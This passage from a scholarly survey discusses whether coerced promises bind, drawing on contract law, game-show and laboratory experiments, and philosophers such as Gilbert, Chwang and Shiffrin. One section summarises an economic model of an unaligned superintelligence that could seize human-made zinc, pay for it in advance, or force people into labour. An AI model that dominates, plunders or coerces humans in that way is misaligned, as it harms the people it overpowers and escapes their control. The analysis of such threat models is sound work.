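Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would have the court check afterwards whether the seller's costs had really risen enough to make the threat credible. If courts could do this perfectly, the buyer could safely agree to any demand and the court would cancel the bluffs, so sellers would gain nothing by bluffing. Courts could also cap the increase at the smallest amount that would persuade the seller to deliver, which is $10,000 in the example. Even if courts failed to recognise a real rise in costs one time in five, the parties would still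 reach the same agreements, though sellers would ask for an increase 25 per cent larger to make up for the risk.

They also criticise the usual legal test, which is whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. In their view the test adds nothing, because a buyer with a good alternative would have refused to pay more. Worse, it cancels agreements when the buyer most needs the seller to believe her.

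Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, extended the argument to coercion in general, including plea bargains. If the stronger party would really carry out his threat, a rule that lets the weaker party escape her promise later may only lead him to carry out the threat now. They accept that relief helps the weaker party if the threat was a bluff, or if the prospect of relief would have stopped people from making such threats at all.

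Both exceptions apply to many muggings. Killing a victim who has no cash gains the mugger nothing and exposes him to a murder charge, so he might well walk away if she refused to promise. He also armed himself in order to make threats, and a rule that made them unprofitable might have deterred him. By contrast, the workshop's costs rose for reasons unrelated to making threats.

Schelling's kidnapper is harder to classify. His threat to kill is credible, because a living prisoner could send him to jail. Yet he might never have kidnapped anyone if he had known that any promise he extracted would be worthless. Refusing to enforce the promise may therefore lead to this prisoner's death but protect other people from kidnapping, and only something like the break-even calculation can determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

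A threat may also be credible because the threatener invested in making it so. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015) argue in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress* that victims should be able to cancel promises obtained this way if the threatener invested only to transfer wealth to himself and not to create any. A mugger's gun is an investment of this kind.

Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, makes a related objection to relying on credibility alone. He points out that threats contrived to extract an agreement can be credible, because making the threat affects whether the threatener carries it out. A gangster who burns down the shop of anyone who refuses to pay him earns nothing from the fire itself, but if he spares one shopkeeper who refuses, the next will not believe him. It would be perverse to enforce a shopkeeper's promise to pay just because the gangster's threat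 was credible.

Elhauge asks instead whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody could have made the threat. The workshop would have broken its contract anyway, so its warning was uncontrived. The gangster would have had no reason to burn the shop without the threat. This test is close to Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings. It also explains why a promise to the workshop can benefit both sides, while the gangster's business only moves money from shopkeepers to him.

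### Selling goods that do not exist yet

Robbers sometimes have a reason to trade with people they could plunder, as the economist Peter Leeson showed in a 2007 model based on late precolonial west central Africa. Bandits can seize only goods that already exist, so producers who make just enough to live on leave little to plunder. Bandits who want more have to pay in advance, and the trade is possible because the producers can promise to deliver later.

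In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI in his model is unaligned, meaning it does not care about human welfare, but it wants zinc, which humans produce. Humans cannot punish it or escape from it, and it deals with them only once, so it has no long-term reason to keep them prosperous.

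The humans choose first. If they produce a large stock of zinc, the AI takes it. If they produce only what they need, there is so little to steal that the AI gains more by spending its effort elsewhere. It can either ignore them or pay now for zinc they will make later. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where E is the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, I is what it gains by ignoring the humans, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a later benefit compared with an immediate one. If the zinc is worth 100 and ignoring the humans is worth 80, β must be at least 0.8.

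Thompson finds that the humans never break their promise, because the AI would come back and take what little they have. But his payoffs leave out the work of making the zinc, which the humans could avoid by breaking their word once they have the advance. They would break it if doing the work were worse for them than losing what the AI could seize. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay the advance, just as the motorist refused to take Parfit's driver home. The promise is reliable only if the AI still has a credible threat or the humans are willing to keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

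It is also doubtful that this promise is coerced, because the AI could leave the humans alone and instead offers them something better. The model therefore explains why weak people benefit from being able to make reliable promises to dangerous ones, which is Schelling's point about the right to be sued. It does not show that anyone should keep a promise extorted by a threat.

A larger doubt is whether the AI would leave humans in peace if they had nothing worth stealing, as the argument assumes. It might want the land they live on, or might harm them as a side effect of some other project. In the second case, Thompson suggests, humans might pay the AI to limit the damage. An AI strong enough to take everything might also be able to force people to work. Thompson expects a patient AI to keep its slaves healthy because they would then produce more. That reply depends on the AI having a long-term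 interest in human output, which the AI in the credit model does not have.

### Whether people keep promises they were asked to make

All these arguments depend on how often people keep such promises. Chwang thinks a coerced promise is poor evidence of what the promiser will do, and the most closely related experiments somewhat support this view.

Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a Dutch television game show in *Promises and cooperation* (2010). A quiz eliminated three of the five contestants, and the remaining two each chose whether to share or grab a sum of money. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took it all, and if both grabbed, they got nothing. Before choosing, each made a short speech. Some volunteered a promise to share, and the presenter asked some of the others directly whether they would. Players who volunteered a promise were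 about 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who did not, but promises made in answer to the presenter did not predict whether a player would share.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) gave more detail about the same players, 138 people in 69 episodes with a median prize of €1,683, in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*. Overall, 43 per cent shared. The rate was 73 per cent among those who volunteered a promise, 26 per cent among those who promised when asked and 28 per cent among those who made no promise. About 45 players volunteered a promise and 19 promised when asked, although these two numbers appear to be swapped in the article's table.

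Players who meant to share may have been more likely to promise before the presenter asked. The lower rate of sharing among those who promised when asked therefore does not show that asking made players less honest. A fairer comparison is between the players who promised when asked and those who never promised, because neither group had volunteered. The two groups shared at almost the same rate, which suggests that the extracted promise had little effect. But 26 per cent of 19 is only five people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result substantially.

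The 2012 study also tested how well people can read others' intentions, which matters to Parfit's driver because his face gave him away. The 169 participants watched episodes and estimated how likely each player was to share. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for those who grabbed. They could not tell true volunteered promises from false ones. They did better when players were answering a question from the presenter, raising their estimates by 10 points for those telling the truth and lowering them by 4 for those lying, though very few of the players who were asked told the truth. Real captors probably cannot read their prisoners nearly as well as Parfit's motorist could read the driver.

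A later laboratory experiment qualifies the game-show result. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, had the person who would rely on the promise ask for it. Player A could end the game, giving both players €5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep €14 and leave A with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave A €12 unless it came up 1. In 84 pairs, A could send B a written message before B replied. In another 31, only B could write.

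When A could write first, 73 per cent asked B to promise or to cooperate, and 95 per cent of the Bs they asked made a promise. Half of them kept it, about the same rate as people who volunteered a promise across both versions of the game. Asking increased both the number of promises and A's trust in B. Of the As who obtained a promise by asking, 86 per cent went on to trust B, compared with 67 per cent of those who received a promise when only B could write.

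The two studies had different results on whether promises given on request are less reliable than volunteered ones, possibly because the game-show presenter had nothing to lose, while A was about to risk money on B's answer. The stakes were also far larger on television. Another experiment suggests that choice matters. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, an account from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that a promise made people more honest when they actively chose to make it, but not when "Yes" was already selected.

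None of these experiments involved anything close to a threat. A game-show player who refused to promise might have looked greedy on television, and player B risked losing a few euros. In both games, a broken promise would hurt someone who had done nothing wrong. A mugger's victim has a much better excuse for not paying, so one might expect her to keep her promise less often than the players did, but nobody can calculate from these results how much less often. Researchers usually let their subjects refuse to promise, partly because many researchers don't consider a forced promise to be a promise.

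Parole better illustrates what can make such promises reliable. A prisoner who broke his parole had shown that he was no gentleman, Friedman writes, and his own side treated him accordingly, so the captor did not have to rely on the prisoner's conscience alone. A mugger has no such assurance, because few of his victim's friends would think less of her for stopping the cheque.

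## Whether a forced agreement binds at all, 1993 to 2011

Many philosophers have doubted that a forced promise is a promise. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), Margaret Gilbert argued that people can force one another into real agreements, and that every such agreement creates an obligation to keep it. She thought a person can have an obligation and still be right to violate it, so she did not mean that victims should pay muggers. John Deigh and David Owens later each argued that some forced promises bind. In 2011, Chwang replied to Gilbert that forced promises are possible but have no moral force.

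### Two arguments that forced agreements are impossible

One argument holds that a genuine agreement, by definition, creates a moral obligation to keep it. Someone who agrees to something at gunpoint has no such obligation, so she has not really agreed. The political philosopher A. John Simmons extended this reasoning to people who seem to accept burdens such as military service when their only alternative is to emigrate. He thought such harsh terms could not bind them, so they had not agreed to anything.

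Gilbert replied that people normally know when they have made an agreement. If the argument were right, they would first have to judge whether the pressure on them was morally as bad as coercion, which can be hard to tell. The judges in *Times Travel* disagreed about where to draw a similar line, but the travel agency already knew that it had signed something. People also assume that an agreement took place when they say things like "He forced me to agree". Gilbert accepted that they might be confused, but thought only a powerful argument could show it.

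The other argument is that agreements are voluntary by definition and that coercion makes them involuntary. Gilbert thought this confuses two meanings of "voluntary". Suppose a trickster covers up a contract so that Betty thinks she is giving him her autograph. Betty never decides to sign the contract, whereas at gunpoint she would decide to sign it, however much she hated doing so. Gilbert argued that an agreement has to be voluntary only in the sense that the person decides to make it, which most frightened people can still do.

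Chwang considers both replies decisive and applies them to promises as well as agreements. They show that the mugger's victim has promised, but not that she owes him anything.

### A lock with two keys

Gilbert needed an account of agreements to explain what the victim owes. In her example, Mike proposes that he walk the dog at three and Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine. Philosophers usually treat this as an exchange of promises, but Gilbert saw two problems. If Mike promised first, he would be bound before Jane was, whereas an agreement seems to bind both people at once. And if Mike then failed to walk the dog, Jane would still be bound by her promise to feed it, but Gilbert thought that once one side breaks an agreement, it no longer binds the other.

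Gilbert proposed that an agreement is a decision that two people make together. They create a joint commitment when each openly expresses willingness to accept the plan with the other. She compared this commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, since neither can keep it taut alone. A person can cancel a private decision by changing her mind, but neither party can cancel a joint commitment without the other.

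Gilbert thought this explains why agreements create obligations and private decisions do not. If Molly decides to eat in the factory cafeteria, she has a reason to go there only until she changes her mind. A person cannot end an obligation that way, even one that comes from a pointless agreement. If two friends agree that one will leave the room and say "Bip" while the other says "Bop", neither can call it off alone.

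Gilbert's account does not require the two people to be free from threats. A victim who agrees to post $100 in return for her release has openly accepted the plan, so she has a joint commitment with the mugger that she cannot cancel without his consent. This odd result makes many people doubt that coerced promises bind. It is a little less odd on Gilbert's account because a joint commitment ends when someone breaks it, so if the victim lets the payment date pass without paying, she is no longer bound.

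### Why the victim may break it

Gilbert distinguished obligations that depend on the whole situation from obligations that come from an agreement. Suppose Sally is out walking when a child falls and breaks an arm. She has an obligation to help at once. If an old person nearby then has a heart attack, Gilbert thought, Sally no longer has an obligation to help the child immediately, because the situation has changed. Suppose instead that Sally agreed to go to a party and missed it to save a life. She acted rightly but still broke her agreement, because the obligation of an agreement lasts as long as the agreement does, whatever else happens.

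Gilbert concluded that the argument from obligation fails because it switches between these two kinds of obligation. Coercion may well prevent the kind Sally has to the child, but that does not show that the agreement creates no obligation of its own kind.

Gilbert gave the example of Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. Ben may later say that he owes the father nothing. Gilbert could accept this, since the father may have no moral right to the marriage and no ground for complaint if Ben backs out. She insisted only that Ben should take his agreement into account. If he enjoys an evening with Emily and finds that he wants to marry her, but is indecisive, the agreement may help him go through with it. In another example, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks her house. She may have a moral duty to break the agreement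 by escaping as soon as he leaves the room.

Gilbert also warned that someone's agreement does not rule out coercion, because people can agree under coercion. She noted that judges had sometimes rejected a charge of rape because the victim had consented.

These examples leave the mail-in mugger's case open, because posting $100 is neither a duty nor a disaster. Gilbert left the question of when someone may break an agreement to judgement, so she gave no rule for whether the victim should pay. Her explanation of the bond suggests that it is weak in this case. She held that dropping a private decision, unlike breaking a joint commitment, ignores nobody else's "legitimate interest", and the mugger has no legitimate interest in the money.

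Gilbert thought her account made it harder to dismiss Hobbes's view of conquest. The philosopher David Schmidtz had found it implausible that a conqueror could justify his rule by making his captives pledge allegiance to save their lives, and suggested reading Hobbes as only describing how rulers arise. Gilbert answered that a genuine pledge gives the captives a reason to obey, as a shrewd conqueror may realise. Her answer does not show that the conqueror has a right to rule, which is what Schmidtz doubted.

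### Deigh on surrender and Owens on parents and judges

The American philosopher John Deigh defended a narrower position in "Promises under Fire" (2002). Hawley (2017), in *Coercion and Lies*, summarises it as the view that promises made under coercion in war can bind, so a defeated side may owe it to the victor not to resume fighting. Deigh thought all parties benefit from being able to communicate and make commitments even while they are enemies.

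His best case is a soldier who waves a white flag or falls to his knees. The enemy may hold his fire if he can rely on these signs. If soldiers often start shooting again after surrendering, their enemies will stop taking prisoners. This reason to honor a surrender holds whichever army is in the right and whether or not the soldier chose freely. Deigh (2008) reprinted the essay in *Emotions, Values, and the Law* with four others that challenge the idea that responsibility, commitment and political obligation depend on the will.

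Deigh's point about the white flag can hold even if the soldier owes nothing to an unjust enemy. A false surrender endangers later prisoners, and the soldier may owe it to them not to make one.

In "Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise" (2007), the British philosopher David Owens asked which threats invalidate a promise. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he calls a promise invalid if breaking it does not wrong the promisee, and he compares two accounts of when duress makes a promise invalid. On the fault account, it does so when the promisee acted wrongly in obtaining the promise that way, and on the injury account, when the promisee wronged the promiser by obtaining it that way.

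The two accounts give different results in an example from Chwang, though he uses it for a different purpose. Amber wants to offer Beatrice a job but is too lazy to deliver the contract, so she forces a passer-by, Carrie, at gunpoint to deliver it. Beatrice accepts the job knowing what happened. Because Amber has acted very wrongly towards Carrie, the fault account seems to release Beatrice from her promise. The injury account does not, which is more plausible here because Beatrice has no complaint of her own.

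Owens favours the injury account. According to Hawley, Owens argues in his 2012 book that coercion invalidates a promise only if it wronged the promiser. His best examples are parents who threaten punishment to make a child promise to behave, and judges who do the same to make offenders promise to reform. If the punishment is fair, neither the child nor the offender is wronged, so the promise can be valid. An offender who then commits another crime has broken his promise as well as the law. Pufendorf had similarly held that an agreement made from fear of a lawful authority is valid.

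*A Simple Theory of Promising* (Owens 2006) described a common view on which people value promises because they want to know what others will do. By 2007, as Chwang reports, Owens was arguing that promises also matter because they give the promisee authority over what the promiser does. A child who would say anything to avoid punishment tells a parent little by promising, but the parent could still gain the standing to hold the child to the promise.

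### Chwang on what promising is for

Chwang argues that people value promising because it gives them the power to take on obligations by themselves. A mugger who extracts a promise is imposing the obligation on his victim, so she is not using this power. There is therefore no reason to think that her promise has moral force.

He compares promising with consent, which lets people give permission just as promising lets them take on duties. If a mother frightens her child into consenting to have his tonsils out, the surgeon may still have good reason to operate, but the child's consent is not part of that reason.

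Chwang also rejects the compromise that every promise has some moral force, which the wrongness of coercion outweighs in bad cases. In his view, the moral rule covers only uncoerced promises, so a coerced promise has no force to outweigh. He adds that what Amber did to Carrie does not weaken Beatrice's promise to Amber, as it would if wrongful coercion reduced a promise's force. This argument works against a crude version of the compromise, but Owens might reply that only a wrong to the promiser counts.

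His main argument also has a gap. Schelling's prisoner would want the power to bind himself, since it might save his life, and he would choose to use it. So it is not obvious that a power people value for letting them choose their obligations must fail whenever someone threatens them. Chwang's diabetic has no more choice than the prisoner, yet Chwang thinks the diabetic is bound. The prisoner's case differs because another person made his situation worse to get the promise. That is a good reason to release him from his promise, but it concerns the kidnapper's conduct more than the purpose of promising.

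### Four cases and a dilemma

Chwang tests his thesis on four cases that other philosophers had used against it: surrender, the shotgun wedding, parental discipline, and judges who demand promises of reform. He first objects that real-life versions of these cases mostly don't involve coerced promises. A victorious army keeps its weapons, parents can still punish a child tomorrow, and a court can send the police after an offender. The threat continues, and the promise adds nothing to it. The promise matters only if we suppose that the victor melts down its weapons after the surrender, or that Emily's father has a fatal illness and will die before the wedding. Chwang thinks such cases are too artificial to show that any real practice depends on coerced promises.

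This overlooks the fact that captors sometimes sent prisoners of war home on parole. A paroled prisoner might fear recapture, but his captor had given up most of his power over him and relied largely on the prisoner's word.

Chwang then poses a dilemma. The person making the proposal either would or would not be morally permitted to do what he threatens. If he would not, he has made a threat, and the resulting promise is empty. If he would, his proposal is an offer, because it makes the other person better off than she was entitled to be. Nobody has coerced her, so her promise can bind.

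In Chwang's shotgun wedding case, Ben has made Emily pregnant. If her father has no right to shoot him, Ben's promise adds nothing to any reasons he already had to marry her. Chwang compares him with Johnny, who stamps on another child's sandcastle and whose mother puts a gun to his head to make him promise to apologise. If Johnny never apologises, he does wrong by not apologising, but breaking the promise is not a second wrong. If the father were entitled to shoot Ben, marriage would be a lenient alternative and Ben's promise would count.

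The other two cases work in the same way. A mother is entitled to give Johnny ten minutes of quiet time for stamping on the sandcastle, so letting him promise to apologise instead is an offer. A court that is entitled to jail a shoplifter for a week makes him an offer if it releases him in return for a promise to behave. If it threatens to execute him, his promise is worthless, though he still should not steal.

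In the surrender case, Chwang imagines a country called Winning that will annihilate its enemy, Losing, unless Losing promises to lay down its arms for good. If Losing started an unjust war and Winning is permitted to fight to the end, Winning's terms are an offer and Losing should keep its promise. Otherwise the promise does not bind Losing. Chwang illustrates this with France under German occupation. If one citizen argued against starting a resistance because France had promised not to fight, another could reasonably answer that Germany had no right to make the threat that produced the promise.

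One objection is that Losing might raise the white flag before anyone demands its surrender, and that attacking an enemy who lowered his guard in response would be dishonourable. Chwang replies that a threat need not be spoken. If Losing knows that Winning will keep killing until it sees a white flag, Winning has coerced Losing into raising one. He thinks the sense of dishonour is strongest when the losing side was the aggressor, and in that case the surrender was an offer anyway. Seana Shiffrin later gave more weight to whether the victim proposed the promise.

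The example of France settles less than Chwang suggests. Nearly everyone thinks the French were free to resist, but Gilbert could agree, since the evils of the occupation would outweigh almost any promise. Many members of the resistance could also have said that only their government had promised. And Chwang's dilemma treats the two promises alike, though the soldier who shoots from behind a white flag seems to do something worse than the citizen who joins a resistance a year later, even if both face the same unjust enemy.

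The dilemma also depends on how one separates threats from offers. Chwang says he need not choose a baseline for this, because a promise made in response to an offer is not coerced on any baseline. But if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, and Germany would otherwise have destroyed France, then Germany's terms were an offer and Chwang's thesis would not release the French. He reaches the right answer about France only if the baseline is what Germany was entitled to do.

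Even that baseline gives an awkward result for blackmail. Someone who knows about a crime is usually permitted to report it. If he demands a promise of $10,000 for keeping quiet, the dilemma implies that he has made an offer and that the promise can bind. Yet English courts have released people from agreements made under such threats. Chwang could say that it is wrong to use a permitted act to extract money, but then whether the threatened act was permitted would no longer determine whether the promise binds.

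Like Zimmerman, the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that some offers coerce. In his view, this happens when someone must choose between two evils and greatly prefers one, as when a worker in a miserable job is offered another that is also miserable but much better. Chwang thinks this misuses the word "coerce," because the worker remains responsible for taking the job. If necessary, though, he would limit his thesis to promises made in response to threats.

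### Why the mugger learns little

A promise with no moral force could still be useful if it showed what the victim was going to do. Chwang argues that a forced promise usually doesn't show this, because the victim has an excellent reason to say the words whether or not she means them.

The mugger might do better with a victim who gives herself away when she lies, since he could make her promise to pay and watch her face. He would then be relying on her expression rather than her promise. Kavka's toxin puzzle also raises doubt about whether a fully rational victim could even intend to pay.

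Offers raise a similar problem. If someone will pay me $1,000 today for promising to look after his house next month, I have a reason to promise even if I don't mean to do it. But I would probably want other people to trust me with their houses, whereas few people want muggers to trust them. Chwang adds that breaking the promise to the house owner is also more wrong than breaking a promise to a mugger.

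Gilbert had suggested that there is a reason to force people to agree, because those who agree know that they have an obligation, and some will act on it without asking whether they should. This is compatible with Chwang's view, since he accepts that the attempt may succeed if the victim mistakenly thinks she is bound. Gilbert and Chwang disagree about whether she would be mistaken.

### Bill's promise to Charlie

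Chwang also considers a promise to someone who has done nothing wrong. Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie doesn't know about the threat. Chwang thinks Bill's promise has no moral force, but that Charlie's reliance on it may still give Bill a reason to help. He compares Bill with Smith, who never promised anything but knows that Jones mistakenly expects his help. Smith has a reason to help if being let down would be much worse for Jones than helping would be for Smith.

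If Bill owes Charlie only what Smith owes Jones, he can probably fulfill that duty by warning Charlie early enough for him to find someone else. But if the promise binds Bill, he needs Charlie's permission to stay at home.

Bill's promise seems valid under the wording of Owens's 2007 abstract, because duress invalidates a promise only when the promisee wronged the promiser, and Charlie has wronged nobody. Under the formula that Hawley reports from Owens's later book, it matters only whether the coercion wronged the promiser, so Bill would be released. Hawley leans towards Chwang's answer. She thinks it would be dangerous to give forced promises their normal force just because the promisee is innocent, and wrong for other people to enforce them.

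She adds that a forced promise can create other reasons to perform. Suppose a colleague threatens to speak ill of a teacher to the dean unless she promises to mark his students' exams. She owes him nothing, but if he leaves the exams unmarked, the students will not graduate unless she marks them. This approach also seems right for the bandit's innocent sister. The traveller need not pay her, but if she has made plans that depend on the money, he should tell her that it isn't coming.

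### Different uses of "obligation"

Gilbert and Chwang disagree partly about words. Chwang denies that the mugger's victim has any additional *moral* reason to pay. Gilbert is inclined to think that the obligations of agreement are not moral obligations, and allows that the mugger may have no moral right to the money. She could also accept that the promise is invalid in Owens's sense, since the victim may break it without wronging the mugger. Chwang and Owens mostly agree about children and shoplifters. Both think a promise made to avoid a fair punishment can bind, though only Owens calls it coerced.

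But Gilbert and Chwang disagree about whether the victim has any reason to pay because she promised. Gilbert holds that an obligation is a reason a rational person acts on if nothing counts against it. Chwang writes that once the victim is safe, she has no good reason to pay, "moral, prudential, or otherwise".

A promise that is no trouble to keep tests this better than an expensive one, which the victim has an obvious reason not to pay. Suppose the mugger makes his victim promise to say "Bip" in her kitchen at noon the next day, and at noon she is in the kitchen with nothing else to do. On Gilbert's account she has a reason to say it and apparently none to keep silent, so keeping silent would be irrational. That is hard to believe. If she had made the same promise to a friend and forgotten, she might feel that she owed the friend a small apology, but she would hardly feel that she owed the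 mugger one.

Gilbert could reply that refusing to do what a mugger wants has some value, and that this outweighs such a trivial obligation. But the same reason would count against keeping any promise to a mugger. Her view would then differ from Chwang's in practice only if the obligation were sometimes strong enough to outweigh it, and she does not say how strong the obligation is.

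## Promises that the victim offers, 2014 to the present

Chwang held that no coerced promise gives the victim a moral reason to keep it. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts this for promises that the threatener dictates, but not for promises that the victim thinks of and offers. She argues this in "Duress and Moral Progress", a chapter of her book *Speech Matters* (2014).

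### The shop-owner's offer

*Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (Shiffrin 2019), a reply to critics of the book, gives the example of a racketeer who wants a shop-owner to promise him $500 a week and says that otherwise he will not be able to keep the local arsonist away. If she promises the $500, the racketeer has "scripted" the promise, and it has no moral force. Suppose instead that she refuses to pay but mentions that she needs a new clerk, promises to hire the racketeer's son, and asks whether that will keep her shop safe. She has initiated this promise, and Shiffrin thinks it has substantial moral force.

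The shop-owner may be just as frightened in the second case. But she has set some of the terms that end the crisis, and by accepting them the racketeer acknowledges that she has her own point of view. If she then hires the son, she shows the racketeer that people will keep promises to him despite what he did, which may be a first step towards trust.

In a 2012 lecture at Boston College, Shiffrin compared a mugging victim who hands over his wallet with one who offers his ring instead. According to The Heights' *Promises Made Under Duress Still Carry Weight, According To Law Expert*, she argued that a victim who negotiates has to recognise that he is talking to another human being, and so has to give his promise some weight. She also argued that people can be responsible for choices they make in situations they should never have been in, since many serious moral choices arise in such situations.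 This shows that the victim has to answer for what he says under threat, but not that he owes anything, because "I said it to stay alive" may be a good answer.

Shiffrin's main reason is that even enemies need some way to make commitments, or they could end their conflicts only by force. Blankfein-Tabachnick's review of the book, *Property, Duress, and Consensual Relationships* (2016), highlights her comparison between lying and misusing the white flag in war, which soldiers must respect even though they are allowed to kill one another. Deigh had defended promises of surrender on similar grounds.

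Shiffrin insists that her argument does not depend on predictions. In her account of lying, she asks whether people could openly act on the liar's motive and still have the trust they need to deal with one another morally. She presents the chapter on promises as continuing the same theme, so she doesn't need the figures Paley lacked on lives saved and robberies encouraged. But her argument seems to prove more than she wants, because a kidnapper and his prisoner need a way out just as badly when the kidnapper names the terms.

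### What the shop-owner has to do

Shiffrin puts several limits on the initiated promise. The racketeer has no standing to demand the job for his son, and no court should enforce the promise, since that would "throw the weight of the community behind the aims of the coercer". Simpson (2015) quotes this passage in a review that shares the book's title, *Speech Matters*. The shop-owner must still count the promise as a reason to hire the son, though other reasons might outweigh it.

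Shiffrin's view is close to what Pufendorf called an imperfect promise. It also resembles Smith's view of the traveller and the highwayman, except that Smith was concerned with the traveller's honour and Shiffrin is concerned with the wrongdoer's chance to return to decent relations with other people.

### Whose words they are

Hawley describes a debate that helps explain why Shiffrin gives dictated promises no force. The philosopher Tim Kenyon compares someone who renounces his religion under torture to an actor speaking lines, and argues that an audience that knows about the torture should not hold the victim to what he said. Roy Sorensen objects that victims would not try so desperately to avoid saying such things if the words did not count as theirs. Kenyon answers that victims' pride and dignity are at stake whether or not they are asserting anything.

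Shiffrin could say that when the shop-owner promises the racketeer $500, he knows that his threat produced her words. The comparison with torture is imperfect, though, because a torturer may want only to hear the words, whereas the mail-in mugger wants his victim to mean them and to act on them the next day.

It can also be hard to tell whether the victim or the coercer came up with the promise. Suppose a mugger says, "Make me an offer." His victim chooses the terms, but only because he told her to. Shiffrin counts a promise as dictated if the coercer dictates it "directly or indirectly", which may cover this case. If it doesn't, a mugger who understood Shiffrin's view would have reason to ask for an offer instead of naming a sum.

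Another doubt is whether the racketeer acknowledges anything new when he accepts the offer. *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress*, the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, argues that a threat, unlike physical force, works only if the victim deliberates, so the two people must already recognise each other as rational agents. If that is right, the racketeer acknowledged the shop-owner's ability to reason when he first demanded $500. Shiffrin can reply that exploiting the shop-owner's ability to reason is different from listening to her proposals. That is true, but a racketeer might accept the job for his son merely because he thinks it is worth more than $500 a week.

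### Saprai's case for going further

Saprai thinks Shiffrin should have rejected the dominant view entirely and agreed with Hobbes that the coercer gains a right. He thinks this position fits moral and legal practice better and makes moral progress more likely. His legal evidence, as Shiffrin reports it, is that a contract made under duress is voidable, not void. He infers that even a dictated promise gives the coercer a right to performance, though other considerations can outweigh that right.

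Shiffrin asks what those considerations would be. They cannot include the threat, or the fact that the coercer chose the words, because Saprai thinks the right exists despite both. The victim's change of mind cannot be enough, since a promise she could drop at will would be only an intention. If the burden of performing is enough, the right will hardly ever matter, because nearly every promise worth extorting is burdensome to keep. If only an enormous burden is enough, a coercer can make money by squeezing his victim "just hard enough but no harder".

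She also explains the legal rule differently. On her account, it gives the victim an additional power and implies nothing about the coercer's rights. In *Austin Instrument v Loral*, the supplier, Austin, demanded a second contract as well as a higher price on the first. If the second contract had been void, Loral could not have enforced it. Because it was voidable, Loral could wait and then decide whether to cancel it or make Austin deliver. International law supports her explanation, since a coerced treaty is void and the victim loses even the terms that favour it.

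Shiffrin's other explanation is less convincing. She suggests that courts call a contract void when both parties are equally to blame for it, as with an illegal bargain, and voidable when only one has a special complaint. But the states that made coerced treaties void did not think the invaded country was equally to blame.

Saprai and Shiffrin agree that a voidable promise may help a victim escape, but Shiffrin thinks it helps only slightly. The coercer must either believe that the victim will not cancel the promise or make her promise not to cancel it, and he would then have to wonder whether the second promise was any more reliable than the first.

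Her question to Saprai also applies to her own view. If the burden of keeping a promise that the victim initiated can outweigh the promise, most such promises will have little effect, because captives usually offer something burdensome. She is in a better position than Saprai, since she can at least say that the victim chose the burden, but people bargaining for their lives may offer everything they own.

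### Other replies

David Owens and Rae Langton each wrote a critical essay on the book, and Shiffrin replied in *Back-door Lies and Promising under Coercion* (*Mind*, 2020). She wrote that they had raised problems she had not tackled in the book, and she called some of her answers tentative.

Owens's earlier work shows one place where the two views diverge. On his injury account, a promise's validity depends on whether the promisee wronged the promiser in obtaining it. The racketeer wronged the shop-owner whether he asked for $500 or accepted the shop-owner's offer of a job for his son, so it makes no difference who thought of the terms. Shiffrin could agree that breaking the promise would not wrong the racketeer, but she adds that a promise can be invalid in Owens's sense and still give the shop-owner a reason to keep it.

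Simpson finds Shiffrin's picture of communal relations "misleadingly all-or-nothing". Her argument assumes that people can rebuild relations with muggers and murderers. If so, he argues, they can surely rebuild relations with someone who tricked a mugger. Lies and broken promises may make this harder, but not impossible. He suggests that people have a reason not to trick muggers, but that an emergency can override it. This criticism applies most strongly to Shiffrin's strict view of lying, since she already allows that a promise the victim initiates is not binding in the ordinary way.

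Blankfein-Tabachnick accepts that people need reliable communication in order to act as moral agents, but points out that they also need goods such as other basic liberties and a decent material standard of living. A duty to keep one's word therefore has to compete with these needs. As an alternative to Shiffrin's approach, he considers how such goods are distributed. For a ransom, this means asking how the payment would affect the victim as well as trust. A captive who loses her home by paying also loses some of the security she needs to run her own life, and the money goes to the person with the least claim to it.

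### Why duress undermines consent

In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) rejects the natural answer that the victim did not choose freely. In his nightclub cases, which Kiener and Patterson borrowed, the owner gives in as willingly to a lawful threat as to an unlawful one, but only the unlawful threat invalidates his consent.

White makes a similar comparison in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who hands in his reports late, but may not threaten to slash his tyres. The employee might much prefer the slashed tyres, in which case the wrongful threat puts less pressure on him than the permissible one. White thinks a wrongful threat is usually wrong because it makes the victim responsible for the threatener's good behaviour. If a man says he will beat you up unless you stay out of Malibu, it becomes your job to make sure he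 doesn't.

Dougherty goes further and argues that consent can be invalid without any threat. In one case, a man called Angry knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. He doesn't want this to happen, so he warns her, and she lets him pinch her. Dougherty thinks her consent is invalid even though Angry was not trying to control her. In another case, a trustworthy friend tells a woman that a certain man smashes the glasses of people who refuse to let him pinch them. The man has said nothing to her, but Dougherty thinks her consent to being pinched is still invalid.

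Dougherty concludes that consent is normally invalid when three conditions hold:

1. The person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal.
2. She has a legitimate complaint against that person for making the penalty depend on her refusal.
3. Her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives.

The third condition excludes wrongs that have nothing to do with the pressure. If a customer promised never to make even legitimate threats, then threatens to take his business elsewhere, he breaks his promise, but the owner's consent is still valid. English courts require the penalty to be hard to resist in economic cases, but Dougherty is inclined not to require this.

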